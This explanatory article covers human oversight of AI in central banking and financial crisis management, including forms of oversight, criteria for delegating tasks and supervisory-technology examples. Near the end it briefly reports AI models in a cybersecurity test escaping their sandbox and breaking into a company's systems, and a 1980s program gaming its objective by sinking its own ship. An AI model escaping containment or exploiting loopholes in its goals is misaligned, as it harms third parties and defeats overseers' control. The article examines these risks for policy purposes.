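# Human oversight of AI decisions in systemic financial crisis management

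## Financial crises, the authorities that manage them, and the forms of human oversight

Central banks, supervisors and other financial authorities use artificial intelligence (AI) to monitor the financial system, and the banks and funds they oversee use it to trade, lend and manage their cash. Human oversight of AI in crisis management concerns which of these systems' actions need a person's approval when the financial system is under strain, which a person only monitors, and who can stop the system. In routine work, the same decision recurs thousands of times and a mistake usually does little harm. Systemic crises are too rare to offer such practice. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, cite a database in which the typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, spends one year out of 43 in a systemic crisis.

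A systemic crisis is a failure of financial services broad enough to threaten a recession. The collapse of one firm is systemic only if it causes others to fail or leaves households and companies without payment services or credit. *Elements of Effective Macroprudential Policies* (IMF-FSB-BIS, 2016) similarly defines systemic risk as the risk of widespread disruption to financial services with serious consequences for the real economy.

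### How a shock becomes a systemic crisis

Crises begin in different places, but Danielsson and Uthemann trace all of them to the same few weaknesses. One is leverage, because a firm that funds most of its assets with debt loses a large share of its own capital when those assets fall slightly in value. Another is the flight to liquid assets, as firms under stress put survival before profit and seek cash or assets they can quickly turn into cash. The last is opacity, because lenders who can't see which firms hold the losses pull back from every firm that might hold them.

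A hypothetical bank has £100 billion of assets: £10 billion in cash, £30 billion in bonds and £60 billion in long-term loans. Depositors and other lenders supplied £95 billion of its funding, and the remaining £5 billion is the owners' capital. A rumour about bad loans spreads, and depositors withdraw £20 billion. The bank pays half of this from its cash and has to sell bonds to raise the rest. Other banks are selling in the same week, and the price of bonds drops by 10%. To raise £10 billion, the bank has to sell bonds it had valued at £11.1 billion. The bonds it keeps also lose 10% of their value, so it loses £3 billion in total. Its capital falls from £5 billion to £2 billion, and the ratio of its assets to its capital rises from 20 to more than 38.

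The bank's loans are so far unaffected, but a further 12% fall in its remaining bonds would wipe the bank out. Other banks with the same bonds have taken a loss without selling any, and their depositors cannot tell from outside how large it is. Whoever withdraws first gets paid in full, so each depositor has a reason to hurry. A rush to withdraw funding or sell assets before others do is called a run.

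In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the European Systemic Risk Board, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) list five sources of systemic risk. Two of them arise inside the invented bank, which has leverage and a mismatch between deposits that customers can withdraw today and loans that are repaid over years. The other three arise in the system around it. They are exposures that many firms share, the web of contracts between firms, and services with so few suppliers that nobody can replace one that fails. Their example of opacity is the American insurer AIG in 2008. It had exposures across the system that even its counterparties mostly could not see, and when it ran into difficulty they rushed to close their positions.

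The invented bank's decision to sell was sensible from the standpoint of microprudential supervision, the day-to-day oversight of the safety and conduct of individual firms, because a bank that needs cash should raise it. Macroprudential policy aims to keep the financial system as a whole stable, and by that standard the same sale is part of the problem because it pushes down the price for everyone else. The IMF, FSB and BIS warn that the two perspectives can call for different actions, both in booms and under stress. An AI system whose only objective is to keep each bank safe could recommend the sale to every bank at once.

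### Who does what

Crisis management has four stages. Prevention means strengthening firms and markets before a crisis, and detection means noticing that trouble has started. Containment keeps the trouble from spreading. Resolution is the official procedure for dealing with a failing bank while keeping its vital services running.

Supervisors do most of the work of preventing crises. They check that each bank holds enough capital and liquid assets, and they collect much of the information needed to detect crises. A central bank, or a committee in which it has strong influence, usually oversees the financial system as a whole. These bodies are designed to work slowly, and according to IMF-FSB-BIS they often hold formal meetings quarterly or twice a year. That schedule suits decisions about how much capital banks should build up during a boom, but it is too slow for responding to a run.

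Containing a crisis falls first to the institutions that can act the same day. A market operator, the company that runs an exchange or another trading venue, can apply a circuit breaker, a rule that pauses trading when prices move beyond a set limit. The central bank can act as lender of last resort, providing cash to a bank that has exhausted its other sources. The ECB's *What is a lender of last resort?* (2019) sets out the usual conditions. The bank may be illiquid, meaning that it cannot repay all its depositors now, but it must be solvent, meaning that it can repay them in the long run. It must also pledge collateral, which the central bank values at a discount (a "haircut"), pay a higher interest rate than for ordinary funding, and repay the loan once conditions return to normal. The conditions are strict because banks that counted on rescue would take larger risks.

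Emergency lending alone involves several decision-makers. In the euro area, the national central bank makes the loan and bears the risk, but the ECB's Governing Council can object by a two-thirds majority if the loan would interfere with its own tasks. In Britain, under the Bank of England's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the Treasury and the banking supervisor, the Bank offers liquidity to the financial system on published terms but needs the Treasury's authorisation to give emergency assistance outside them.

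If lending cannot save the bank, the resolution authority takes over. In the euro area this is the Single Resolution Board (SRB), working with national authorities. In Britain it is the Bank of England, which keeps this role separate from its role as lender. Most failing banks go through ordinary insolvency. The SRB's *Resolution* explains that resolution is for a bank that is failing or likely to fail, that no private or supervisory measure can restore in a short time, and whose insolvency would harm the public interest. Shareholders and creditors are then supposed to bear the losses. During the global financial crisis, the British government had no credible resolution regime and instead put £137 billion of public money into the financial sector (Bank of England, 2023).

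The finance ministry decides on public money, and the British memorandum applies this rule to any amount, however small. If the Treasury finds a serious threat to financial stability, it can also direct the central bank to support firms that the central bank judges insolvent. Danielsson and Uthemann regard political control in the worst crises as inevitable, because rescuing the system may require changing the law or moving large sums from one group to another, and only elected leaders have the legitimacy to do that. They cite Switzerland's handling of Credit Suisse in 2023 as an example of the law bending to circumstance. An AI system built into one authority would therefore have access to only part of the decision, and would work to objectives that ministers might change overnight.

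### What the AI does, and whose it is

Authorities can use AI in a financial crisis in three ways. A model can forecast that a bank will probably run out of cash by Thursday. A system can recommend lending the bank £10 billion against its bonds. An AI agent, which carries out a chain of actions without approval of each one, can value the bonds, take them as collateral and send the money. The definition of AI in the EU's AI Act, which Cecchetti and colleagues reproduce, covers all three because it lists predictions, recommendations and decisions among an AI system's outputs.

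Many authorities would like to stop at the second step and keep decisions for people. Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that this limit will last. An AI system may represent the financial system internally in a form that its operators cannot understand. If it then presents one option that looks sensible and another that could be disastrous, the official has little choice but to take the first, and may not learn which other options the system discarded. Danielsson and Uthemann also expect authorities to reach this position gradually, without openly deciding to, as they give the system harder tasks after it succeeds at simple ones.

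The argument is strong for advice that nobody can check in the time available, but weaker when the official can test the recommendation against other information. For instance, an official can look up whether a bank owns the bonds it wants to pledge. How far a recommendation differs from a decision therefore depends on how much of it a person can verify before the deadline.

Who owns an AI system matters as much as what it does. An authority chooses its own AI, sets its objectives, can switch it off and is responsible for the results. Danielsson and Uthemann point out a drawback of scale. An authority that relies on a single AI engine will repeat a mistake in every case, whereas perhaps one of many human supervisors would make it.

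Firms use AI to serve their own interests. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann, 2019) lists optimisation against the system among the ways AI can destabilise finance. Harm does not require malice. If a hundred treasury systems each correctly calculate that their bank should sell bonds today, the result is the same fire sale as in the invented example, only faster. The authority does not approve these decisions individually and may learn of them only from the price. Authorities and firms may also end up renting AI from the same few vendors, in which case a risk that the vendor's model fails to detect would be missed by both the bank and its supervisor.

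### Forms of oversight, on one loan

On the morning when the invented bank needs £10 billion, it has not yet sold a bond. If the central bank has an AI system that can read the bank's accounts, value its collateral and make the payment, people can keep control of the loan in four ways. The times below are rough orders of magnitude.

With a human in the loop, the system proposes an action and a person must approve it. The approving official has to know whether the bank is solvent, which can depend on how its bonds are priced. The bank has £5 billion of capital at the bonds' old price but £2 billion at the distressed price. If its loans are worth 4% less than the accounts show, a loss of £2.4 billion, the bank is solvent at the old price and insolvent at the distressed one. The central bank's decision to lend will itself help determine which price prevails. A valuation on a screen therefore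 cannot settle whether the bank is solvent, and the official also needs recent knowledge of the loan book and some idea of why others are selling. Someone who already knows the bank might reach a judgement in a few hours, while a newcomer would need days. In Britain, an emergency loan outside the published terms would also need a decision by the Treasury, and the Bank of England must supply the information early enough for ministers to decide properly.

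With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The official no longer assesses each borrower from scratch, but she has to recognise a loan that is going wrong, such as one to a bank whose requests grow by the hour, and know what she can still undo. Once the bank has paid the money out to departing depositors, the central bank has only its claim on the bank and the collateral. The time she has to check a loan is the gap between the system's decision and the payment. A built-in delay of fifteen minutes is enough for a reasonable check on one bank, but if forty banks apply together, she has about twenty seconds for each, which is too short for meaningful supervision.

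Cecchetti and colleagues raise the possibility that authorities might use AI to manage central bank lending at intervals too short for people to keep up with. People could not approve each loan or usefully monitor it at that speed, so they could only make decisions in advance or halt the whole operation.

Under pre-commitment, people set the rules and limits in advance and the system applies them without further approval. For example, the central bank might decide in March that any bank with a clean recent examination can borrow up to £10 billion against listed bonds at a 15% haircut. In October the system checks that a bank meets the conditions and lends the money. Ordinary central bank lending on published terms is similar, although staff still run it. The people who write the rule must know which situations it will meet, what a wrong loan would cost and how banks will behave once they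 can count on the money, but they don't need to know the particular bank's condition in October. Writing the rule takes weeks or months, and applying it takes no human time on the day. The weak point is the examination, which may be out of date by the time the system relies on it. A rule that fits past crises can also fail in the next one, whose details, as Danielsson and Uthemann stress, are likely to be new.

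The power to stop is the ability to end the system's action altogether. In automated trading it is usually a kill switch, which cancels orders and stops the system from acting. For the loan, it would block further payments and leave earlier ones in place. Recognising the need to stop can take far longer than the seconds it takes to press a button. The person must also know who will handle the requests still waiting, and whether depositors will read a sudden halt as news that the bank is insolvent. A stop button is of little use unless staff can take over the lending by hand. Danielsson and Uthemann fear that an authority could come to depend so heavily on an AI system that it no longer dares to turn it off.

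An authority can combine these forms. It might let the system lend the first £2 billion under a fixed rule, require a signature for the rest, and keep the ability to stop both. The right combination depends on how fast the crisis moves and on the task's data, its objectives and the harm an error could do. Danielsson and Uthemann include the last three among the six questions they propose for assigning work to AI. The authority has fewer options when firms run the AI. If a bank's treasury system sells bonds, only the bank's own staff are in or on the loop. The central bank and the supervisor can set limits beforehand, and someone with the legal power can halt the trading.

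## Deciding which tasks AI may be given

An authority has to decide separately for each task whether to use AI, because checking a bank's monthly return has little in common with rescuing a banking system. Danielsson and Uthemann, who work at the London School of Economics and the Bank of Canada, propose asking six questions about each task. The questions cover the data, how far the rules change, the objectives, who has authority, who is responsible, and how serious the consequences of a mistake would be.

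### The six questions

The question about data is whether the system has enough examples to learn from and whether those examples include everything that matters to the decision. A fraud model can train on millions of past payments, but a model of bank rescues has few cases, and their records omit much of what shaped the outcome, such as what a finance minister told a central bank governor by phone.

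Danielsson and Uthemann use "mutability" to mean how far an authority changes the rules in response to events. The formula for a bank's capital ratio can stay the same for years, while the terms on which a government will support a bank can change over a weekend. An AI system can read a new rule as soon as it is published, but it can't follow one that officials are still arguing about.

On objectives, they ask whether people can give the system a clear goal and monitor its actions against it. Their cautionary example is EURISKO, a 1980s program that beat all its human opponents in a naval wargame. It sank its own slowest ship so that the rest of its fleet could manoeuvre. A human admiral would have known not to do this even without a rule against it. An AI system told to prevent large banks from failing could find a similar loophole and recommend unlimited loans to banks that are already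 insolvent.

Authority depends on whether one official could make the decision, a committee would have to approve it, or several institutions would have to decide together. Responsibility depends on whether a court or a parliament could trace the harm to a person. Danielsson and Uthemann worry especially about private firms, because a bank that profits when its AI breaks the law can claim it didn't expect the violation, and a prosecutor can't put an algorithm on trial. Finally, they sort the consequences of a mistake into small, large but manageable, and catastrophic.

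They do not weight the answers or set a pass mark, so the authority has to judge for itself whether a task is suitable for AI. A task could have ample data and clear objectives and still be unsuitable because a single mistake would be a disaster.

### Seven groups of tasks

Danielsson and Uthemann apply the questions to seven groups of tasks. Their answers, in slightly plainer wording, are these:

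| Task | Data | Change in the rules | Objectives | Who decides | Responsibility | Harm from a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, compliance, consumer protection | Ample | Very little | Clear | One authority | Mostly clear | Small |
| Microprudential risk management, routine forecasting | Ample | Very little | Mostly clear | One authority | Clear | Moderate |
| Crime and terrorism | Limited | Very little | Mostly clear | Several | Moderately clear | Moderate |
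| Attacks by other states | Limited | Complete | Complex | Several, across borders | Moderately clear | Very severe |
| Resolution of a small bank | Limited | Partial | Clear | Mostly one | Mostly clear | Moderate |
| Resolution of a large bank, severe market turmoil | Rare | Complete | Complex | Several | Often unclear | Severe |
| Global systemic crisis | Very rare or none | Complete | Complex and conflicting | Several, across borders | Unclear even afterwards | Very severe |

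A task that rates poorly on one of these questions usually rates poorly on the others, but scarce data alone does not make a task dangerous. Data on small bank failures are also limited, yet the objective is clear, one authority makes most of the decisions, and a mistake does moderate harm. When a large bank fails, the authority may follow the same legal procedure, but it has fewer precedents, several other institutions have a say, and the objectives are harder to state.

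### Routine risk management and a global crisis

Danielsson and Uthemann do not assign forms of oversight to these tasks. The pairing below is inferred from their answers, and its details are invented.

A supervisor has an AI system that reads the daily liquidity reports of 200 banks and orders any bank close to its limit to report more often. The data are ample, so staff can test the system on thousands of old reports and measure how often it errs. If the error rate is low, they can let it act and check a sample afterwards, with a human on the loop. The rules change little, so a limit that staff wrote in January will still apply in June, which makes pre-commitment practical. The objectives are mostly clear, but a bank may be near its limit because one large customer moved money for a day, and such a case should go to a person before the system acts.

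A single official has the authority to order extra reports and can therefore delegate that power and take it back. Responsibility is clear as long as the supervisor keeps a record of the delegation. A mistake at one bank does moderate harm, because an unnecessary order takes up some of the bank's staff time and the supervisor can cancel it the next day. These answers support a human on the loop, with a human in the loop for unusual cases. Staff also need the power to stop the system, because if it misreads a line of the reporting form, it will misread it for all 200 banks.

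If several large banks in three countries lose their funding in the same week of a global crisis, an AI system that recommends which to support and which to close will have few or no comparable cases to learn from. Nobody can measure its error rate, so a person should approve each recommendation. The rules may change completely during the week, sometimes by emergency legislation, so authorities cannot commit in advance to any step that depends on them. The goals also conflict, because protecting taxpayers may mean losses for depositors or foreign creditors. People have to rank those goals before the system can compare the options.

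Several institutions in several countries hold authority, so "a human in the loop" means a group of people who each approve their own part. Responsibility may stay unclear even after the crisis, but having a named person sign each decision would at least limit the confusion. The consequences are very severe and often irreversible, so a power to stop the system is useful only before a bank is closed or a loan is paid out.

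All six answers support human approval in a crisis, but none of the questions is about time. In *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) expect AI to shorten crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours. They conclude that keeping a human in the loop will not be enough for the response and may be counterproductive, and they recommend liquidity support that starts automatically.

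An authority can reduce this conflict by asking the questions about individual tasks, since managing a global crisis involves hundreds of them. Adding up deposit withdrawals has ample data and a clear objective even in the worst week, so an AI system can do it while a person monitors it. Choosing which country's taxpayers bear a loss has neither. However, the authority needs to answer the questions for crisis conditions. Pricing a bond is routine on most days, but during a run the price can determine whether a bank counts as solvent.

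### Why crises defeat learning from data

Danielsson and Uthemann cite a rate of one crisis year in 43 for each country, based on a database by Luc Laeven and Fabian Valencia. At that rate, 40 countries would together have about 47 crisis years in half a century. An AI system could learn less from those years than their number suggests, because one crisis can last several years and strike many countries at once, as in 2008. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, adds that most financial data describe ordinary outcomes, and that there are no data on how large trades affect liquidity.

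The few crises on record also differ in their details. Before 2008, lenders bundled risky American mortgages into complex securities, and banks kept the safest and the riskiest slices, for which their risk models were poor. Danielsson and Uthemann consider this obvious in hindsight but practically impossible to spot beforehand among an almost infinite number of signals. Nobody had an overview of the market for these securities. Some of the necessary data did not exist, and the law prevented authorities from combining much of the rest.

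They go further and call it almost axiomatic that crises surprise the authorities, who would otherwise have prevented them. This is partly true, because prevented crises don't appear in the data and the record therefore over-represents the dangers that supervisors missed. But surprise isn't the only reason for failure. Danielsson's teaching slides from August, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also list a lack of political will to deal with instability that is already on its way. An AI system might well detect such a crisis, but a correct warning would still not give the authorities the will to act.

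More data would not fully solve the problem, because people change their behaviour when an authority uses the data to control them. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. For example, an AI system might find that banks with cash worth 10% of their assets survived earlier funding squeezes, and the supervisor might then require banks to hold that much. Weak banks could borrow cash for the reporting date, and the ratio would no longer distinguish them from strong ones. Danielsson and Uthemann cite a real example from before 2008, when the reported capital of institutions that later failed showed no sign of trouble.

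The Lucas critique, from a 1976 paper by the economist Robert Lucas, is that people's decisions depend on the policy in force, so a pattern that held under one policy may not hold under the next. The banks in the example may have kept 10% in cash because they doubted that the central bank would help them. If the central bank promises to lend freely, they have less reason to hold cash, and thirty years of data on their caution become a poor guide to what they will do.

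Danielsson applies the critique to neural networks, the mathematical structures behind most current AI. He compares them to a giant vector autoregression, a standard statistical model that forecasts several economic series from their past values. Such a model captures how the series moved together but doesn't identify the decisions that caused those movements. To predict a new policy's effects, a network needs training data from policy experiments, meaning cases in which an authority acted differently and someone recorded the response, but crises provide very few of these.

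Endogenous risk, which market participants create by reacting to one another, is a further obstacle because it is visible mainly under stress. For example, suppose that each 1% fall in a bond's price leads banks to sell enough to push the price down by a further *k*%. A 1% shock then causes a total percentage fall of 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *k*). In calm years banks have spare cash, *k* might be 0.3, and the price falls by about 1.4%. In a run *k* might be 0.9, and the same shock causes a fall of 10%. A model trained only on calm years can estimate the 1.4% precisely and still underestimate the fall in a run by a factor of seven.

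Danielsson and Uthemann write that the trading algorithms several investment funds used in the summer of 2007 had learned to sell when prices fell, but had no information about what would happen if they all sold together. They expect AI systems that interact to be prone to pre-emptive runs, as people are, even if every system is fully rational.

Recent experiments support that expectation. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) tested seven large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that learn from text. In one experiment, fifteen copies of a model played bank depositors who could keep their money in the bank or withdraw it over twelve rounds. The bank would survive if they kept it there. Nobody told the agents to cause trouble, but the bank failed in 77% of the runs, including every run with four of the seven models. In a similar experiment with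 lenders to a company, 83% of the runs ended in default.

These percentages are not forecasts for real banks, because Fu and colleagues chose conditions in which both survival and failure were possible and ran each model only five times per experiment. Their agents also reported a probability of withdrawing, which the simulation used to randomly decide whether they withdrew. A depositor that reports a 10% chance in each of twelve rounds has a 72% chance of leaving at some point, so even low probabilities can be enough to start a run. The experiments still count against the idea that smarter participants will avoid runs by themselves. When depositors could form coalitions and bind themselves to stay, the failure rate fell to 26%, which suggests that the rules mattered a great deal.

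### Wrong-way risk and the growth of trust

Bankers use the term "wrong-way risk" for an exposure that grows as it becomes more dangerous. For example, a bank faces this risk if it insures its bonds with a company that will collapse in the same crisis as the bonds. The wrong-way risk of AI is that it tends to be least reliable when the decisions entrusted to it matter most. Danielsson and Uthemann trace this to the lack of relevant data on crises and to how people come to trust a system.

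That trust comes from ordinary work. A system that was right in every year except crisis years would be right in 42 years out of 43, or about 98% of the time. Its operators could watch it for decades and find no reason to doubt it. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that people were also sceptical of automatic aircraft landing until it proved itself. But aircraft land every day in all kinds of weather, so their record covers the conditions that worry passengers, while a supervisory system's record may contain no crisis.

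The 2025 brief compares the result to the Peter principle, the idea that organisations promote people until they reach a job they can't do. An authority might start with a system that summarises bank reports. The summaries are good, so a year later the system ranks banks by risk. Managers then plan inspections around the ranking, and banks near the bottom of the list get fewer visits. When a funding squeeze arrives, the central bank uses the ranking to decide which banks to lend to, because it is the only up-to-date guide to which banks are sound. Each step looked sensible, but nobody decided that an AI system should judge solvency in a crisis.

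Danielsson and Uthemann call this adoption by stealth. Adoption can also begin without managers' knowledge. Danielsson warns of "shadow AI", where employees use commercial chatbots without permission and take advice that nobody has vetted. He also expects automation to remove junior jobs in risk management and operations, which would leave fewer people able to oversee the systems later. The remaining staff may develop automation bias and accept output they should question.

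Many institutions answer that they will always keep a human in the loop. Danielsson and Uthemann do not find this promise credible, because a firm that takes people out of the loop can be faster and cheaper than its competitors. The argument is much stronger for banks than for authorities. Danielsson himself observes that supervisors face no equivalent competitive pressure, and that procurement rules and old habits slow them down. Savings and good results will still tempt authorities to take people out of the loop. One practical defence would be to ask the six questions again whenever a system's output is put to a new use. In the ranking example, managers would have asked them again when they began to plan inspections around the ranking.

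Outside confirmation may be less helpful than it appears. If the authority and the firms use the same models, they will all reach the same reassuring conclusion, and Danielsson warns that officials might take their agreement as evidence that the conclusion is correct.

### What better models could change

Danielsson and Uthemann's 2024 description of AI as something that "merely matches patterns" and lacks human understanding now looks outdated. In slides from December 2025, Danielsson mentions a Google system that took two days to solve a problem about drug-resistant bacteria that Imperial College had worked on for years. The system offered five valid hypotheses, one of them new. The objection that AI can't learn from so few crises is therefore weaker now, because a capable model might reason about a crisis it has never seen or run experiments to make up for the missing history.

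*CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experiments help an LLM agent choose between two remedies in a simulated market that is about to crash. The agent could force indebted traders to reduce their positions before the crash, or place a standing offer to buy that would absorb forced sales. The better choice depends on what drives the crash in that market. Some agents could first try both remedies in a laboratory copy. The simulator then carried out both on a separate version of the market and measured the agent's "regret", the gap between the result of its choice and the best available result.

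Across 24 new simulated markets, access to the laboratory cut one agent's average regret from 8.9 to 3.8 units, a reduction of 57%. The 95% interval for the reduction was wide, from about 1 to 9.5 units. The comparisons for two other agents were incomplete, though in a separate exploratory study all four agents did better with the laboratory. Lu and colleagues could provide the outcomes of options that nobody chose, which history can't. Their agent also practised on a close copy of the market it would face, an advantage no central bank has, because the laboratory and the final test shared the same underlying settings and differed mainly in their random events.

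A central bank would first have to know how real firms react when their survival is at stake, and calm periods do not provide that information. The firms' own AI might provide part of it. In their 2025 brief, Danielsson and Uthemann propose direct links through which an authority's system could query private systems about how they would respond to a shock. The answers would be useful to the extent that, in a real crisis, the private systems responded the same way and people did not override them.

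Past crises are a poor test of whether newer models have overcome the shortage of data. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) describes look-ahead bias, which arises when a model has trained on information that was not available at the time of the forecast. A model trained on accounts of the collapse of Lehman Brothers may give excellent advice for September 2008 by recalling what happened. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) proposes several ways to detect this bias in macroeconomic forecasts, and *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) distinguishes between memorising an outcome and using that memory in a forecast. A clean test requires a crisis that begins after the model's training ends. Vendors replace their models far more often than systemic crises occur, so most models will go out of use before such a test is possible.

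Greater capability helps less with the problem of setting objectives. In July 2026, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Danielsson cites this as a case of AI pursuing a narrow objective in an unexpected and harmful way. The models were far more capable than EURISKO, and their capability made the harm possible. A better model may interpret a vague instruction more sensibly, but there is no correct instruction for it to infer when finance ministers disagree about who should bear the losses.

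Authority and responsibility depend on institutions. Forecasting well doesn't give a model the legal power to spend public money, and parliament can't dismiss a model for bad decisions. Legislators could give an AI system such powers or decide who is responsible for its errors, but they would have to change the law. Better models could therefore improve the answer to the question about data for a global crisis while leaving most of the other answers unchanged.

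### People lack crisis data too

The officials who are supposed to oversee the AI have the same shortage of experience. An official who works in one country for forty years can expect to work through about one crisis year. People also miss rare events outside banking. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) documents that surveys, institutional projections and household expectations all failed to forecast the inflation of 2021.

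Danielsson and Uthemann concede much of this. They write that people struggle with crisis resolution because of scarce data, unknown dangers and changing behaviour, and that AI faces the same obstacles, perhaps more severely in some respects. Yet they also regard crisis resolution as the area where AI could help people most. In 2025 they concluded that AI has no intrinsic advantage over human macroprudential supervisors. It follows that AI is less reliable in a crisis than in routine work, but not that it is less reliable than a tired official dealing with the same crisis.

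Danielsson and Uthemann need further arguments to show that people do better than AI. In VoxEU's *artificial intelligence and financial stability*, they argue that AI relies far more than people on large amounts of data. They also argue that people have invented solutions with no precedent, such as when the Swedish central bank split failing banks into a good bank and a bad bank in 1992, a model that others could later copy. They credit such ideas to groups of people with different training, who share confidential information and draw analogies from other fields.

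The Swedish case is a success chosen in hindsight, and a fair comparison would include improvisations that failed. It is also unclear whether current AI is worse than people at drawing analogies. The value of a varied group is easier to defend, because ten officials with different backgrounds are less likely to make the same mistake than ten copies of one model. That advantage disappears if all ten consult the same model before the meeting. An authority that relies on human judgement in a crisis could therefore ask some of its officials to form a view before they see the AI's recommendation.

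## Overseeing AI in routine supervision and early warning

Financial authorities already use AI widely, mostly to read, sort and rank information for their staff. This software is part of supervisory technology, or "suptech", which also includes tools without AI. Wellington and Resch (2025), in *How financial regulators are using technology to protect consumers*, count 197 authorities in 140 countries with at least one suptech tool, up from 54 in 2022. Their source is the State of SupTech Report 2025, by the University of Cambridge's SupTech Lab and the company Digital Transformation Solutions.

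### What authorities use now

Resch writes in *Financial regulators need to build ethics into their AI systems* that 67% of authorities in the same report are deploying, piloting or exploring AI. "Exploring" can mean anything short of a trial, so we can infer little about daily use from this figure. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, writing for S&P Global, give the report's breakdown for generative AI, which writes text and answers questions. About 30% of authorities were exploring it, 16% had pilots, 16% had limited deployments and only 2% had sustained deployment. By comparison, 30% of financial institutions said they had fully deployed it.

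Supervisors' use of AI is growing quickly, though the survey samples are small. Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* found that about three quarters of 35 supervisory authorities used AI in 2026, compared with 24% in the previous year's survey. The most common use was summarising documents.

Many of the named systems also work mainly with text. The European Central Bank's Athena analyses large volumes of documents. The French supervisor's Veridic extracts the features of life insurance products from their information sheets and ranks the products by complexity. Italy's securities regulator, CONSOB, uses AI to look for misleading environmental claims in bond documents, which cut the time for an analysis from four hours to ten minutes.

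Other systems make predictions or search for misconduct. Namibia uses AI to predict which loans will go bad, and in South Korea about 130 financial institutions jointly train a model that detects telephone scams. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) uses AI agents to detect market abuse. One central bank told Fernández and colleagues that an agent had cut its risk reviews of supervised firms from a week to less than a day. The agent identifies high-risk areas and suggests next steps to human analysts. Most of these tasks have ample data and modest consequences, so they suit AI under the six questions of the previous section.

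More authorities use these systems than have rules for using them. Resch reports that 37% of authorities have no formal governance or ethical framework for AI in supervision, and only 3% have one written specifically for suptech. Regular ethical audits are carried out by 6%, and 12% require training in ethical AI for developers and users. The World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence for Financial Sector Supervision* surveyed 27 authorities in emerging and developing economies and found that staff at 74% of the authorities were already using generative AI, while 26% of the authorities had a formal policy on their own use of AI.

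The FCA is stricter and requires an independent evaluation of every use before deployment. Resch reports that Marlene Amstad, who chairs the Swiss supervisor FINMA, wants a human in the loop for all significant interventions. That leaves open what counts as significant. An order to raise capital clearly counts, but a risk ranking might not, even if it determines which banks inspectors visit this year.

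### One alert, from data to appeal

Brazil's central bank supervises close to 1,900 entities. Its tool ADAM can analyse up to three million loans and other credit exposures to find those for which a bank may have set aside too little to cover expected losses from borrowers who don't repay. According to the World Bank, supervisors then consider the results themselves. The alert below comes from a fictional tool of the same kind.

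A bank has lent £10 million to a hotel company and set aside £100,000, or 1%, to cover losses. The tool receives the loan's size, collateral and repayment record from the bank's monthly report. It compares the loan with past loans to similar borrowers and estimates an expected loss of 6%, or £600,000, so the bank appears to be £500,000 short. But if someone at the bank entered the collateral in the wrong field, the tool treated a secured loan as unsecured, and the estimate is wrong even though the calculation is correct. Such errors are a concern because 64% of authorities in the SupTech report complain of fragmented or inconsistent data.

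The tool sends an alert when the shortfall exceeds a threshold, here £400,000. Suppose this selects 3,000 of the three million loans. At 20 minutes each, the review takes 1,000 hours, or nearly three weeks for ten officials. A lower threshold that selected 30,000 loans would take the same officials about half a year. If their managers still wanted the results in three weeks, the officials could spend only two minutes on each loan, and the human review would be a formality. The threshold therefore depends on the number of staff as well as on the risk.

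The official who reviews the hotel loan looks for information the tool did not have, such as the missing collateral or a fall in bookings. She should also check a random sample of the loans the tool did not select. Otherwise the authority will not learn how many bad loans the tool misses, because checking alerts shows only how many of them are false.

If the shortfall looks real, the authority first asks the bank to explain it. This request places little burden on the bank, so the system could send it automatically while a person monitors the process. An order to set aside another £500,000 reduces the bank's capital, so a named official should approve it.

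The bank may want to contest the order. Danielsson and Uthemann ask how a firm can do this when the AI may not be able to explain its decision in terms that the firm, the authority or a judge would understand. The bank first has to know that an AI estimate played a part and what data went into it. It also needs a reason it can answer, such as "the loan has no collateral", rather than just "the loan scored 0.83". The authority must be able to reproduce the estimate, and a newer version of the model may give a different one. CGAP's *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion*, a brief from a group that works on access to finance, therefore recommends keeping logs, version histories and the reasons for decisions.

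The bank can then ask the authority to enter the collateral and rerun the model. If the estimate falls from 6% to 1%, the bank has won its case. If it stays at 6%, the missing collateral wasn't the real reason for the estimate, and the authority has to find a better explanation. Whoever hears the appeal needs the power to overturn the order and should examine the loan independently, because running the same model on the same data will only repeat the result.

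An appeal of this kind may take weeks. That is acceptable for the hotel loan, because a bank that wins can release the money it set aside. But if an AI system wrongly classifies a bank as insolvent during a run, an appeal is of little use, because depositors will have withdrawn their money before the hearing. When a decision is hard to reverse, the independent check has to come before the authority acts.

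### When every firm has the same engine

Suppose 40 human supervisors each look after one bank, and each has an independent 5% chance of misjudging that bank's hotel loans. On average two banks receive a wrong order, and the chance that all 40 do is practically zero. If a single AI engine with a 5% chance of containing the same error replaces the supervisors, the average is still two banks, but the chance that all 40 receive a wrong order rises to 5%.

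In the bad case, an error in microprudential supervision becomes a macroprudential problem. Forty banks have to set aside more money in the same month, so they cut their lending to hotels. Some hotels then can't refinance their debts and default, and the defaults appear to confirm the engine's estimate.

Suptech can affect lending even when its findings are correct. A 2025 study by Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik, cited by CGAP, examined the Brazilian central bank's suptech, which had revealed inconsistencies in banks' risk reporting. Although the supervisor had not required them to take less risk, the banks responded by tightening credit to less creditworthy firms, which did worse as a result. A false finding at every bank could do similar damage without improving the banks' accounts.

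Individual appeals are a weak protection against an error that affects many banks. A bank can show that its own collateral is missing from the data, but it can't see whether the engine is wrong about hotel loans at the other 39 banks. The authority can detect such an error by comparing the appeals. Ten similar complaints in a week would be a good reason to suspend that type of order until staff have examined the model.

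### Early-warning models

An early-warning model estimates whether a country is heading for a financial crisis. Its training data has a row for each country and year, with columns for variables such as credit growth, house prices and interest rates. Another column records whether a crisis began within the next year or two. The traditional method is logistic regression, which gives each variable a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability. Some machine-learning methods, such as random forests, instead average the predictions of many decision trees, each of which splits the data by a series of yes-or-no questions. They can find combinations that a weighted sum misses, such as credit growth that is dangerous only when interest rates are low.

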